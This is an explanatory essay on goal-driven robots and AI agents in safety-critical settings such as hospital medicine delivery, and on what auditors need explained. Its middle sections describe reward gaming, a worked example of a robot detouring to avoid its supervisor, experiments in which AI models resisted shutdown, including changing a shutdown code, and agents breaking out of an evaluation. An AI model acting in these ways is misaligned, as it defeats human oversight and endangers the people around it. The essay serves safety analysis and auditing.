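# Goal-driven AI systems and the need for explanation in safety-critical operation

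## What a goal-driven system is and who audits it

A goal-driven system is a machine or program that receives an objective from people, or sets one itself, and chooses its own actions over time to reach it. Examples include mobile robots, self-driving cars, and software agents that book travel or write and run code. People buy these systems so that they can say what they want and leave the method to the machine. Anyone responsible for the system's safety needs a way to find out why it acted as it did, because no engineer specified those actions in advance. The designer of a delivery robot can't explain its path around a patient on crutches by pointing to a drawing, as the designer of a conveyor belt could for each of the belt's movements.

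Published definitions agree on the main points. *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2023), a review of methods for making goal-driven systems explain themselves, describes these systems as agents and robots that act independently in an environment to accomplish goals set by people or generated by the system. Their tasks extend over time, and their purposes may change along the way. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes the newest software in similar terms, with AI agents that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed and adapt to changing inputs. It keeps the term "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that split up a larger task and work on it for long periods with little supervision. All of these are goal-driven systems, and so is a robot that has no language model.

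### The parts of a goal-driven system

Hospitals already use robots to carry medicine from the pharmacy to the wards, through corridors shared with patients. According to Relay Robotics' *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots at Winter Haven* (2026), staff swipe a badge, load a lockable bin and tell the robot where to go. The robot navigates by lidar (distance measurement with laser light) and 3D vision, and handles lifts, badge-controlled doors and hallway traffic without human help. Moxi, made by the Texas firm Diligent Robotics, fetches medication and carries lab samples at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and works in roughly two dozen other American hospitals, according to CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* reports that hospitals are adding routes.

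The medicine robot has five parts that matter to someone checking it. Its objective is to get a particular drawer of medicine to a particular ward soon, without hitting anybody. Its perception comes from the laser and the cameras. Its beliefs are the stored records that the program uses to choose an action: a map, an estimate of its own position, a list of moving objects nearby and the last known state of the lifts. The word "beliefs" doesn't imply a mind, and beliefs can be false, as when a porter has shut a door that the map shows as open. The fourth part is a procedure for choosing an action, since at most moments the robot could go on, slow down, wait, take another corridor or call for help. The fifth is feedback. The action changes the situation, the sensors register the change, and the next choice starts from the new situation.

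A classifier lacks most of this. A program that labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" maps one input to one output. Its answer has no effect on the next X-ray, so an auditor can check each answer separately against the correct label. In the robot, one error can lead to another. A wrong estimate of its position sends it down the wrong corridor, where the walls match the map less well and the next estimate may be worse. Its auditor has to judge the whole sequence of steps, since each step may look reasonable on its own.

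*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for harder cases than the classifier. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for turning situations into actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. One example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has the chance to learn this, the two probabilities swap and the mouse chooses left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

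A thermostat fails the test even though it has an objective (the set temperature), a sensor and feedback. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. Kenton and colleagues exclude the thermostat on its own, but they count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. It can also be left out because it has almost nothing to choose, and anyone who has read its one rule knows the reason for every action it will take.

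The route planner on a phone adapts better. If a bridge is marked as closed, it finds another road. It has an explicit objective, such as the least travel time, and beliefs in the form of a map. But only the driver acts, and the driver can ignore the planner's route. If the same program were connected to a motor and a steering system, the whole system would be goal-driven, even with the route-search code unchanged.

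A robot vacuum cleaner has all five parts in simple form. Its goals are to cover the floor and return to its dock, it senses furniture, and it decides where to go next for about an hour without anyone steering. The cheapest models just turn when they bump into a chair leg and have hardly more beliefs than the thermostat does, while others build a map of the rooms. Both kinds fit the definition, but an auditor could learn a good deal more from the explanations of those that build a map.

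### Four designs, and where each keeps its goal

The OECD's definition of an AI system allows for "explicit or implicit objectives", and the difference matters in practice to auditors. Some designs store the goal in a form that a person can read, while in others the goal has shaped the system's behaviour but is not recorded inside it in any readable form.

Reactive systems turn sensor readings directly into actions, one at a time, without a model of the world. In the older kind, engineers write the rules by hand, such as a rule to stop if anything comes within half a metre. The rule contains the distance but not the purpose, which an engineer has to supply from memory or the design documents. In the newer kind, a neural network learns the rule by reinforcement learning, a training method in which the program tries actions and a numerical reward strengthens those that score well. Sado and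 colleagues also classify this as reactive design, at least when the network learns no world model. During training, the goal is readable because it is the reward function. Afterwards, the robot receives the network's weights, a large set of numbers, rather than the reward function.

Kenton and colleagues regard the training process as the agent and the frozen policy, in general, as no agent at all, because most learned policies would change only if someone retrained them in a different environment. That definition seems too narrow for safety purposes, since a frozen policy can knock a patient over as easily as any other policy. Their argument is more useful for locating evidence about a policy's goal. If a learned policy gets its goal-directedness from training, that evidence is in the reward function and the training scenes, which the manufacturer holds and a nurse in the corridor cannot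 access.

Planners are the easiest of the common designs to understand. A planner uses a model of the world to predict what each sequence of actions would lead to, then selects the sequence that scores best on an explicit measure. Suppose the medicine robot can take a short corridor in 80 seconds, passing six people, or a long one in 110 seconds, passing one. If the planner adds a penalty of 10 seconds for each person, the totals are 80 + 60 = 140 for the short corridor and 110 + 10 = 120 for the long one, so the robot takes the long one. With a penalty of 4 seconds, the totals are 104 and 114, and it takes the short one. The two routes tie at a penalty of 6 seconds. An engineer can find the penalty in the code, judge whether it is reasonable for passing close to a patient, and change it.

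Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents go further and organise the whole program around the terms people use to describe one another, following the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human action. The program explicitly stores beliefs ("lift 2 is out of service"), desires and intentions. The desires it is currently pursuing are its goals ("insulin to ward 4"), and its intentions are plans it has committed to and does not reconsider at every step. It typically logs all of these along with its actions, so that a routine can later retrieve the beliefs and goals behind any given action. Sado and colleagues consider explanation straightforward in this design because the reasoning is already in symbols. They also note that people usually have to write the explanatory knowledge by hand and that the logs take up storage. A BDI robot can therefore cite only reasons for which somebody wrote a symbol,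 so its log will not mention a drip stand if no programmer thought to include one.

Vision-language-action models, the newest design and the hardest to place, are neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction in words, and output movements. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides them into a perception module, a "brain" that merges images, words and readings from the robot's own joints, and an action module that issues the motor commands. Some of these models split movement into discrete units and predict them one after another, much as a language model predicts words; others generate a stretch of smooth motion in a few passes. Part of the goal is easy to read because the instruction defines the task, for example "take this to ward 4". The rest is in the weights. The instruction doesn't specify how much room to leave a patient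 with a walking frame, or whether to wait at a blind corner, so the robot will do whatever its training has made likely. In some systems a vision-language model also works as a high-level planner over a separate controller. This can give an auditor intermediate steps to read, though whether the movements follow from those steps is a separate question.

Working robots tend to combine approaches, and Sado and colleagues have a hybrid category for machines that plan at the upper level and react at the lower one. In the latest hospital robots, data determine more of the behavior and human-written instructions less. Diligent Robotics (2026) began rolling out a second generation of Moxi in August with what it calls a World Model, which learns from the whole fleet's experience and is supposed to improve navigation with every deployment. A person can still look up a delivery's destination, but more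 of what happens on the way now depends on learned components.

### Safety-critical operation and the three auditors

Operation is safety-critical when a failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. The term applies to how a machine is used rather than to a type of machine. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, contrast the autopilot of an autonomous vehicle with a program that recommends music, where a fault is unlikely to endanger life. They also discuss a less obvious case, in which nextVac, a fictional maker of household vacuum robots, wants to sell a line to hospitals and elder care homes. The robots would still clean floors, but the new setting brings additional safety and regulatory requirements, and the company has to decide again how much the robot should disclose about itself, and to whom.

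The medicine robot is safety-critical because it can run into a frail person or fail to bring a drug that someone needs. Manufacturers' figures are of limited help in assessing these risks. Relay Robotics reports a 99.8% delivery success rate in a 2025 pilot with 50 deliveries a day, which amounts to about one failed delivery every ten days. That rate is respectable for logistics, but it does not show what the failed deliveries contained or how many patients had to step out of the robot's way.

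An auditor is a person who checks the system's behaviour before, during or after operation and can have it stopped or changed. Three kinds of auditor deal with the medicine robot, and they differ in how much they can still change.

The engineer who reviews plans before use has more time and can change nearly everything: the penalty for passing people, the map, the training data, and the decision to deploy at all. But the engineer can't observe the actual corridor, and so has to reason about situations that have not happened. According to Winfield and colleagues, safety certifiers, who do similar work, need at least documents that show how the maker tested the system. At higher levels, they also need the source code and, for systems that learn, the composition and origin of the training data. Fleet learning complicates the job, because approval covers the version the engineer examined and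 the next update may behave differently.

A supervisor watching live can change only the current run, by stopping the robot, redirecting it or sending someone to fetch it. The supervisor may have to decide within seconds and may be minding several robots, which Sado and colleagues give as a main reason for making robots more autonomous. They describe an operator display that shows the robot's current goal and intended action, then the reasoning and constraints behind it, and then the expected outcome with its uncertainty. The prediction is probably the most valuable part for a supervisor, who can still act before the predicted event happens.

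The investigator depends entirely on the records somebody decided to store, and can affect only what comes after the event, such as the next software version, the rest of the fleet and the hospital's rules. Winfield and colleagues grade robots by what is recorded. Level 1 is a device that records the scene around the robot, and the next levels add logs of sensor inputs, commands and high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for viewing the log. Their example robot, nextVac, is at level 3 because a cleaning robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Neither condition holds for a medicine robot that finds its own way through crowds and learns from its fleet, so by the same logic its log should include the reasons for its decisions.

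The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues described has since been published as IEEE 7001-2021. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists users, certifiers and investigators among the people the standard serves, and the draft also included the general public and lawyers. None of these five groups quite matches the live supervisor. The nearest is the end user, for whom the draft proposes a "why did you just do that?" function. That suits a puzzled patient, but a supervisor who has to ask may already be too late to intervene. In a small hospital, one technician may act as supervisor, investigator and engineer in the same week, reading Monday's log and approving Friday's update.

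### Data-driven and goal-driven explanation

Most research on explainable AI developed around classifiers and similar programs. Sado and colleagues distinguish their subject, goal-driven explanation, from this work. They describe data-driven explanation as explaining an opaque machine-learning system's decision by its input data, such as which features of an X-ray led to the output "pneumonia". In goal-driven explanation, a robot or agent justifies its behaviour to a lay user, so that the user can form a working understanding of its goals, abilities and limits. A goal-driven explanation would mention the ward, the crowded corridor and the decision to go round, but not the pixels.

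The distinction works well for planners and BDI agents, but it is less clear in current robots in at least two places, one of which is perception. Suppose the medicine robot stops in an empty corridor. The goal-driven explanation is that it was avoiding a person, because its list of nearby objects contained one. This correctly describes the robot's reasoning but doesn't help an engineer who can see that nobody was there. The engineer needs to know what in the laser or camera data made the robot detect a person, which is a data-driven question about a classifier inside the robot. Sado and colleagues cover explanation of an agent's perception as well as of its plans and goals.

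The other overlap is in the choice of action itself. Sado and colleagues include deep reinforcement learning among their goal-driven agents, although a learned policy is the kind of opaque network that data-driven methods were made to explain. The papers they surveyed date from 2016 to 2020, and vision-language-action models, which became common later, have widened the overlap. If a robot using such a model swings too close to a wheelchair, its instruction gives the goal of the trip, and a data-driven method may show which parts of the image influenced the movement. Neither explains why the robot kept the distance it did. That reason is available only if the system produced one at the time and somebody saved it.

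## How pursuing a goal can lead a system to cause harm

The medicine robot can injure a patient while every part of it works as its makers intended. Its written goal may reward something other than a safe delivery. Training may have given it a goal its makers didn't intend, or it may pursue the right goal but act on a false belief. It may damage things that its goal doesn't mention. Some intermediate aims, such as avoiding interruption, help with almost any goal, so a system can adopt them without anyone asking it to. An auditor who wants to catch these failures early needs different information for each.

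### A goal that rewards the wrong thing

Suppose the hospital's software counts a delivery as complete once the robot is within two metres of the nurses' station, and the planner minimises the time until then. The engineer who wrote the condition pictured the robot at the desk, but a robot in the service corridor behind the station is also within two metres, on the other side of a wall. If the corridor is quicker to reach, the planner will send the robot there. The log will then show a fast delivery while the insulin sits where no nurse can see it. The robot's goal is misspecified, meaning that the objective as written rewards something other than what its designers wanted.

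In a well-known 2017 experiment, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one (DeepMind, 2020). The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without the difficult lift. Anyone watching could see the mistake, and an engineer could have predicted it by asking what else would raise the bottom face.

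The mistake is harder to spot in newer robots, because developers often replace the handwritten formula with a reward model, a neural network that scores the robot's progress from camera video. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a reward model called Robometer to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before this training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. In a drug cabinet, the wrong drawer could hold another patient's medicine. Training raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the researchers instead rewarded the arm according to the simulator's record of the middle drawer, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. When they ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before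 the Robometer training to 24.2% after it, and successes rose from 10.8% to 17.5%.

Luo and colleagues start their explanation from an idealised version of the training, in which a run's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). Here r is the run's score and β sets how strongly the training holds the robot to its earlier behaviour. Most failed runs made little progress and scored low, but opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored well. As a rough illustration, if 100 runs include 17 successes, 14 wrong-drawer runs and 69 other failures, and training doubles the weight of the first two, the weights become 34, 28 and 69, for a total of 131. Successes rise from 17% to 26%, and wrong-drawer runs rise from 14% to 21%.

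An engineer who followed the usual practice would have approved this robot. Its success rate was rising, and the reward model seemed accurate because it scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer run, that figure fell to 54%, hardly better than chance. The engineer could have found this problem before training began by scoring the untrained robot's runs and breaking down the results by type of failure.

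General-purpose models have the same weakness when used as judges. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, using only a model's scores as the reward. With GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the robots soon found behaviour that the model rated as successful even though it didn't accomplish the task. They learned fewer than 10 of the tasks this way, compared with 24 using the researchers' own reward model. The researchers had an interest in their own model doing better, and newer models have replaced both judges, but the physical-arm result from Luo and colleagues is consistent with this finding. The theoretical paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* argues that a stand-in reward must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise, though it acknowledges that its definitions are conservative and that limited optimisation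 may be safer.

### A wrong goal that matched the right one in training

A robot can learn the wrong goal even when the written goal is correct. If the insulin went to a ward with blue doors in every training run, a network that learned "go to the ward in the instruction" would score the same as one that learned "take insulin to the blue doors". The first time a ward with white doors needed insulin, the second network would take it to a ward with blue doors instead.

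*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a distinction Langosco and colleagues proposed in 2022 between failures of capability and failures of goal. A robot whose capability fails in a new setting gets stuck or drops things, while one whose learned goal fails does the wrong job competently and so appears to be working properly to anyone who doesn't know what it was supposed to do.

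Vision-language-action models fail in this second way surprisingly often. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene fixed but changed the instruction to name another object that was visible and within the arm's reach. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two related models that also learn to predict future images. With the original instructions, all four completed at least 98% of these simulated tasks. With the changed instruction, the models went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in at most 13%. On real robots, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T in 94.2%.

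The new instruction did reach the network, since simple classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained on the models' internal activity could accurately identify the object it named. An auditor should therefore be careful with any tool that reads a goal out of a network, because it might correctly show that the network has registered "ward 6" while the robot is heading to ward 4.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied what such robots do when they fail. In 381 simulated runs of π0.5 with altered instructions or scenes, 69% followed a behaviour familiar from training, 27% did roughly what the change required, and 4% produced no coherent behaviour. In all nine runs where the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them slightly, the arm detected the shift and corrected its reach, but it targeted and picked up the wrong object.

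The cause seems to be the training data. *APT* (2026) notes that a demonstration contains many pairs of images and movements but only one instruction, so a network can learn to predict the movement from the image and ignore the instruction. Jiang and colleagues found that replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut success from about 97% to 12% or less when ten tasks shared one scene, so that the image no longer identified the task. The networks appear to use whichever cue was enough in training. Chen and colleagues tested a remedy on a real robot arm by collecting demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different layouts. With the number of demonstrations held at 400, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40.

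This failure becomes visible in the corridor when the robot passes the turning for the right ward, which may be too late for a simple correction. According to *RoboThink* (2026), a policy can follow a new instruction only from familiar states, and the middle of the wrong task is often unfamiliar. The engineer can find the problem much earlier by changing only the destination, a test that ordinary success rates don't include.

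### The right goal and a false belief

A patient steps behind a linen trolley. After two seconds without detecting her, the tracking software deletes her from the robot's list of nearby objects. Based on that list, the planner correctly calculates that the quickest way past the trolley is clear, and the robot turns and hits her.

The supervisor sees a robot driving normally until the patient reappears, and then has perhaps a second to react. The supervisor needs to see the software's list of objects next to the camera picture, because the two differ as soon as the software drops the patient from the list. A display of the robot's goal and route wouldn't help, because both are sensible. A record of the list and the picture would also let an investigator distinguish this failure from one in which the patient was on the list but the planner gave her too little room.

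This mechanism has already harmed people on public roads. An Uber test car killed a woman in 2018 after its software detected her but repeatedly misclassified her, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023 after its software misread a collision. Newer perception systems can also misjudge collisions. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tests whether models can watch a short clip from a simulated home and tell if the robot is operating safely, hitting its surroundings or hitting a person. The paper concludes that current models often give visually plausible answers with a weak grasp of physical contact, especially when the robot hits its surroundings. Developers use such models both to guide robots and to monitor them. A monitor built on the same kind of model as the robot may make the same mistake and raise no alarm.

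False beliefs and other small errors also add up over a long task. In a survey of the field, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, warn that one perception failure can spread through a long series of actions, and that the physical results may be irreversible. The basic arithmetic is discouraging even without any spreading. If each step goes right with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, then

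- 10 steps all go right with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%;
- 100 steps all go right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The chance of a faultless run falls below one half at the 69th step. To complete 100 steps without error 95% of the time, the robot would need to be about 99.95% reliable per step, which is one error in roughly 2,000 steps.

Real errors are rarely independent, and not every error ruins a delivery. A robot with good feedback can detect and correct drift. If 1% of steps go wrong and the robot repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time. But acting on a false belief leads to more errors, as when a wrong position estimate sends the robot down the wrong corridor. For a supervisor, a growing gap between the robot's expected position and its sensor readings is a better warning than any single movement.

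### Damage that the goal does not mention

A medicine robot's objective rewards it for arriving quickly and penalizes it for touching people. A drip stand is in its way, a little out from the wall. Waiting for a nurse to move the stand would delay the robot by 20 seconds, while pushing it aside carries no penalty because the objective has no term for stands. The planner therefore chooses to push the stand, which could harm the patient connected to it.

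Side effects like this are common in tests of robot models, and success rates don't show them. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety rules to two existing simulated benchmarks, one for tabletop tasks and one for kitchen tasks, without changing the tasks. A run was unsafe if, for instance, the robot pressed on something with more than 200 newtons, moved a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, or tilted what it was carrying by more than 15 degrees when the task didn't require it. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop runs, but between 18% and 28% of their runs were unsafe. For the nine policies tested on kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one rule.

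Policies that succeeded more often were not reliably safer. In the kitchen, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate, completing 81.9% of its runs, while GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 completed 43.1%. About half of each policy's runs were safe (50.1% and 52.0%, respectively). Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because neither training nor the success test penalises an unsafe path to the goal. When they trained π0.5 to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones, its share of safe runs on one set of tasks rose from 85.0% to 90.8%.

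These percentages depend on what the researchers counted as unsafe. A 5-millimetre nudge to a salt shaker harms nobody, and the simulated scenes contained no people. On one kitchen task, every successful run by every policy broke a rule, which may mean the task or the rule needs changing. Simulators also reproduce brief impacts poorly. But in a small pilot on a real robot arm, Fan and colleagues still counted 4 unsafe runs among 26 successes. That is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows the problem also occurs outside simulation.

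The warning a supervisor gets depends on the type of damage. In these runs, excessive force typically lasted one to four control steps, at most a fifth of a second, which is too short for anyone to press a stop button. The safety margin also showed little gradual decline beforehand. A tilted cup or displaced object usually stayed that way for dozens of steps, so a person watching would have had a better chance to step in.

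Some side effects are foreseeable before the robot moves. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of an arm that has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is leaning on the can. If the arm lifts the can first, the bottle falls, but the run still passes the ordinary success test because the can reaches the plate. The benchmark has 97 simulated tasks, each with an obvious unsafe way to finish and at least one safe way. The researchers ran each of four policies 30 times per task with each wording of the instruction. Under the plain instruction, the policies completed the task in 33.7% of runs but did so safely in only 9.8%, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe. In tasks where the danger was present from the start, as with the leaning bottle, the policies broke the safety condition in 92% of runs. Checking a planned order of actions against a list of which objects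 rest on which would have revealed the fault before the first movement.

Telling the robot to be careful made little difference. When the instruction included a general request for safety, 70% of successes were still unsafe. When it described the bottle and said to move it first, 73% of successes were unsafe, and the completion rate fell to 22%. This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding that instructions can reach the network without controlling the robot's movement. A hospital can't assume that a sentence about drip stands in the robot's instructions has become part of its goal.

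The researchers designed all 97 tasks around a hazard, so 71% is not an estimate for an ordinary kitchen. It also doesn't make sense to rank it against the figures from Fan and colleagues. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that results from different safety benchmarks shouldn't be ranked against each other, because the benchmarks use different robots, hazards and simulators, and differ in whether they count risk per run, per hour or per contact.

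### Avoiding interruption

Some intermediate aims, which researchers call instrumental, are useful for almost any final goal. For example, a robot can't deliver insulin, mop floors or patrol a building if it has been switched off. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued on these grounds, long before today's systems existed, that capable goal-driven systems would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and keep their goals unchanged unless their designers acted to prevent it.

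The medicine robot needs no instinct for survival to behave this way. Suppose that a delivery is worth 10 and that a stop by a supervisor yields 0. In the supervised corridor, 30% of trips end in a stop. A detour avoids the supervisor and costs 1 in extra time. The expected values are

- supervised corridor: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7;
- detour: 10 − 1 = 9.

With these values, the robot takes the detour whenever the chance of a stop is above 10%, so it takes the detour here, where the chance is 30%. A robot that learns from its fleet's past trips could learn that 30% by itself. Nothing in its program aims to evade people, and the supervisor may appear in its records only as a stretch of corridor where trips often end early.

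To an observer, the choice looks harmless or even considerate, because a robot avoiding crowds would take the same quiet route. The supervisor might notice after some weeks that the robot hardly ever comes past. An engineer who could read the robot's calculation would see the cause on the first trip, because the corridor's low score comes entirely from the chance of a stop. An engineer without that access could test for it by moving the supervisor to another corridor, keeping the crowds as they were, and seeing whether the robot changes its route.

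Crediting the robot for being stopped can help, within limits. If the designers credit it with more than about 6.7 for a stop, the supervised corridor is the better choice. If they credit it with more than 10, the robot gains by provoking stops. Stuart Russell and his collaborators have instead proposed making the machine uncertain about what people want and having it treat a stop as evidence of what they want. If the supervisor stops the robot only when it is carrying the wrong drug, and completing such a delivery is worth −50, the detour is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) − 1 = −9. The supervised corridor is worth 7, so a robot that calculated this way would choose it and the supervisor could still stop it.

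Language models have behaved this way in experiments. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model that controlled a robot dog through its camera and movement commands. The model's task was to patrol a room containing a red button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN". When it saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the shutdown code. This happened in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it in simulation. A person in the room would first notice the interference when the dog kept walking after the button press, but a log of code changes would record it as it happened.

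Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined the reasoning of the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro in an earlier software test from Palisade. The team concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and the resistance vanished once they told it that complying with shutdown came first. But *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, 2026) found that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The rate varied widely between models and with the wording and placement of the instruction. It is therefore sensible to include a clear instruction, but not to rely on it to prevent interference. The DeepMind finding also fits the calculation above, in which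 the robot avoids a stop only because it has a delivery to finish.

### What has happened outside tests

The evidence from machines in use is stronger for some of these mechanisms than for others. False beliefs have contributed to injury and death on public roads. For robots, the evidence for the other four mechanisms comes mainly from simulations and a few laboratory machines, and the hospital robot that avoids its supervisors is a worked example, not an observed event. But in July 2026, OpenAI software agents that were supposed to be confined to an evaluation broke into the real systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

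The small number of known cases from hospitals is weak evidence of safety, because delivery success rates don't count pushed drip stands or detours around supervisors. No one can say how often these events occur until hospitals record them.

### Whether talk of goals adds anything

A safety engineer might reply that these are ordinary hazards described in new terms. The two-metre rule is a mistake in the requirements, the blue doors are a gap in the test data, the missing patient is a sensor fault and the drip stand is a missing constraint. Even the shutdown resistance that Google DeepMind examined resulted from an ambiguous instruction. Engineers have methods for all of these problems, and speaking of goals may lead them to look for motives instead of repairing the tracker.

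The engineer's objection largely holds for false beliefs, but it is weaker where the system selects means that its designers never listed. In a conventional hazard analysis, engineers list the machine's functions and consider how each could fail. A delivery robot's list would not include avoiding the supervisor, and in the example no function fails. If the detour were banned, the robot could still avoid the supervisor by waiting for the supervisor's break, which is the better choice as long as the penalty for waiting is below 3. An engineer can predict that substitution from the goal and the numbers, but not by looking only for faulty parts. Fixed limits on speed or force still help because they apply to whatever means the robot finds.

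The experiments in *CriticHack* support this reply. In a second task, the arm had to stack a particular cube while a decoy stood nearby. Before training, Luo and colleagues used the reward model's scores to measure what the training would reward, and from that predicted which of three arrangements would teach the arm to stack the decoy, which nobody had programmed it to do. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had picked, but did not raise them in the other two.

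The concept of a goal explains less about policies that only imitate demonstrations. Chen and colleagues say that their label for familiar behaviour describes what the arm did, not the mechanism behind it, and "shortcut" may be a better word than "goal" for what such a network has learned. The concept is most useful for systems that search for ways to score well, such as planners, policies trained on rewards, and language-model agents. To audit one of these systems, an engineer has to know which other actions it could have taken and why they scored lower.

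## What an explanation of an action contains and how it is made

People who ask why a machine did something usually have an alternative in mind. A nurse who asks why the medicine robot took the long corridor wants to know why it didn't take the short one. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans for three different problems and collected 168 questions about them. There were 157 "why" questions, and about 90% of all 168 questions compared something in the plan with an alternative. An answer to "why A rather than B?" is called a contrastive explanation, and B is called the foil.

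The same action needs different explanations for different foils. Krarup and colleagues retell a story in which the bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, said that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person asking probably wanted to know why he robbed anything. Similarly, "the short corridor was crowded" is a good answer for a nurse who expected the robot to take the short corridor, but not for one who expected it to wait for the next delivery round.

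A complete account of an action would cover the goal behind it, the beliefs it depended on, the plan it belonged to and the alternatives the system rejected. People who ask for an explanation during operation don't want all of that. The foil, which is the alternative they had in mind, helps determine which part to give.

### Reasons and causes

Every movement of a robot has physical and computational causes, such as laser readings, network weights and motor currents. Its reasons are the goals and beliefs that the program used to choose the movement. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) shows how the two connect, using the example of a rover that is driving from waypoint A to waypoint B when its program interprets sensor data as an obstacle. The rover abandons B and drives to waypoint C. If the operator asks why it went to C instead of B, the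 rover can reply that its sensors show an obstacle on the way to B and that it is not supposed to hit obstacles. It could also show the operator an image of what it detected.

The image lets the operator check the rover's belief as well as its reasoning. If the image shows only a shadow, the rover reasoned correctly from a false belief, like the medicine robot that stopped for a person who wasn't there. The engineer then has to look for the cause in the sensor data.

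In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) notes that people mostly explain deliberate behaviour by intentions. Her example is a self-driving car that brakes hard when another car cuts into the lane it was about to enter. A useful explanation is that the car had intended to change lanes and stay safe, found that it couldn't do both, and put safety first.

Montese uses a series of why-questions that starts with a single action and ends with the designer's intentions. For the medicine robot, someone might ask why it turned left (to take the long corridor), then why it chose that corridor (it had fewer people in it), and then why each person counts as much as 10 seconds of travel (an engineer typed in 10). The robot can answer the first two questions from its own records, but only the engineer can answer the last.

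### Logs, justifications, predictable movement and network internals

A log provides raw material for an explanation, but an investigator still has to find the few entries that matter. If the robot records its state 20 times a second, it produces 576,000 entries in an eight-hour shift. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, divides the work into generating the content during the decision, storing it, retrieving what is relevant to a question, and communicating it in an understandable form. Ordinary logging stores data but often skips the first step, so an investigator can't find a corridor the program rejected if the program never recorded it.

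Showing that an action was acceptable, as a justification does, is different from explaining why it happened. Langley imagines a driver who speeds, runs red lights and drives on the pavement to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver can justify this by saying that saving a life comes before traffic law. In Langley's terms, a system has justified agency if it follows society's norms and explains its activities by them. A robot can explain its action accurately without justifying it. For example, "I pushed the drip stand because waiting would have added 20 seconds and pushing carried no penalty" would be alarming to hear but very useful to an engineer.

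People also do the reverse, giving an acceptable-sounding reason after the event that played no part in the decision. Langley doesn't count such rationalisations as explanations. He requires real insight into why the system acted, and concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets do not meet this requirement. That would rule out a growing share of the robots now on sale. His demand for the real reason seems right for safety work, but an auditor can sometimes get part of it from a learned policy, as the reward method described below shows.

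Predictable movement can make explanation less necessary. If a robot slows early and moves to one side well before it reaches a patient, she can see where it is going without being told. But people can learn to predict a robot without knowing its reasons, as staff might with the robot that takes a detour to avoid its supervisor.

Researchers study a network's internals to find causes, but their findings don't explain an action until someone links them to it. For example, the networks that Jiang and colleagues tested had registered the instruction, but that didn't explain why the arms moved where they did.

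### The four abilities

What should a goal-driven system be able to tell the people responsible for it? The most cited list comes from Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. They had in mind a robot that carries out a military mission with little or no contact and afterwards answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. They require four abilities:

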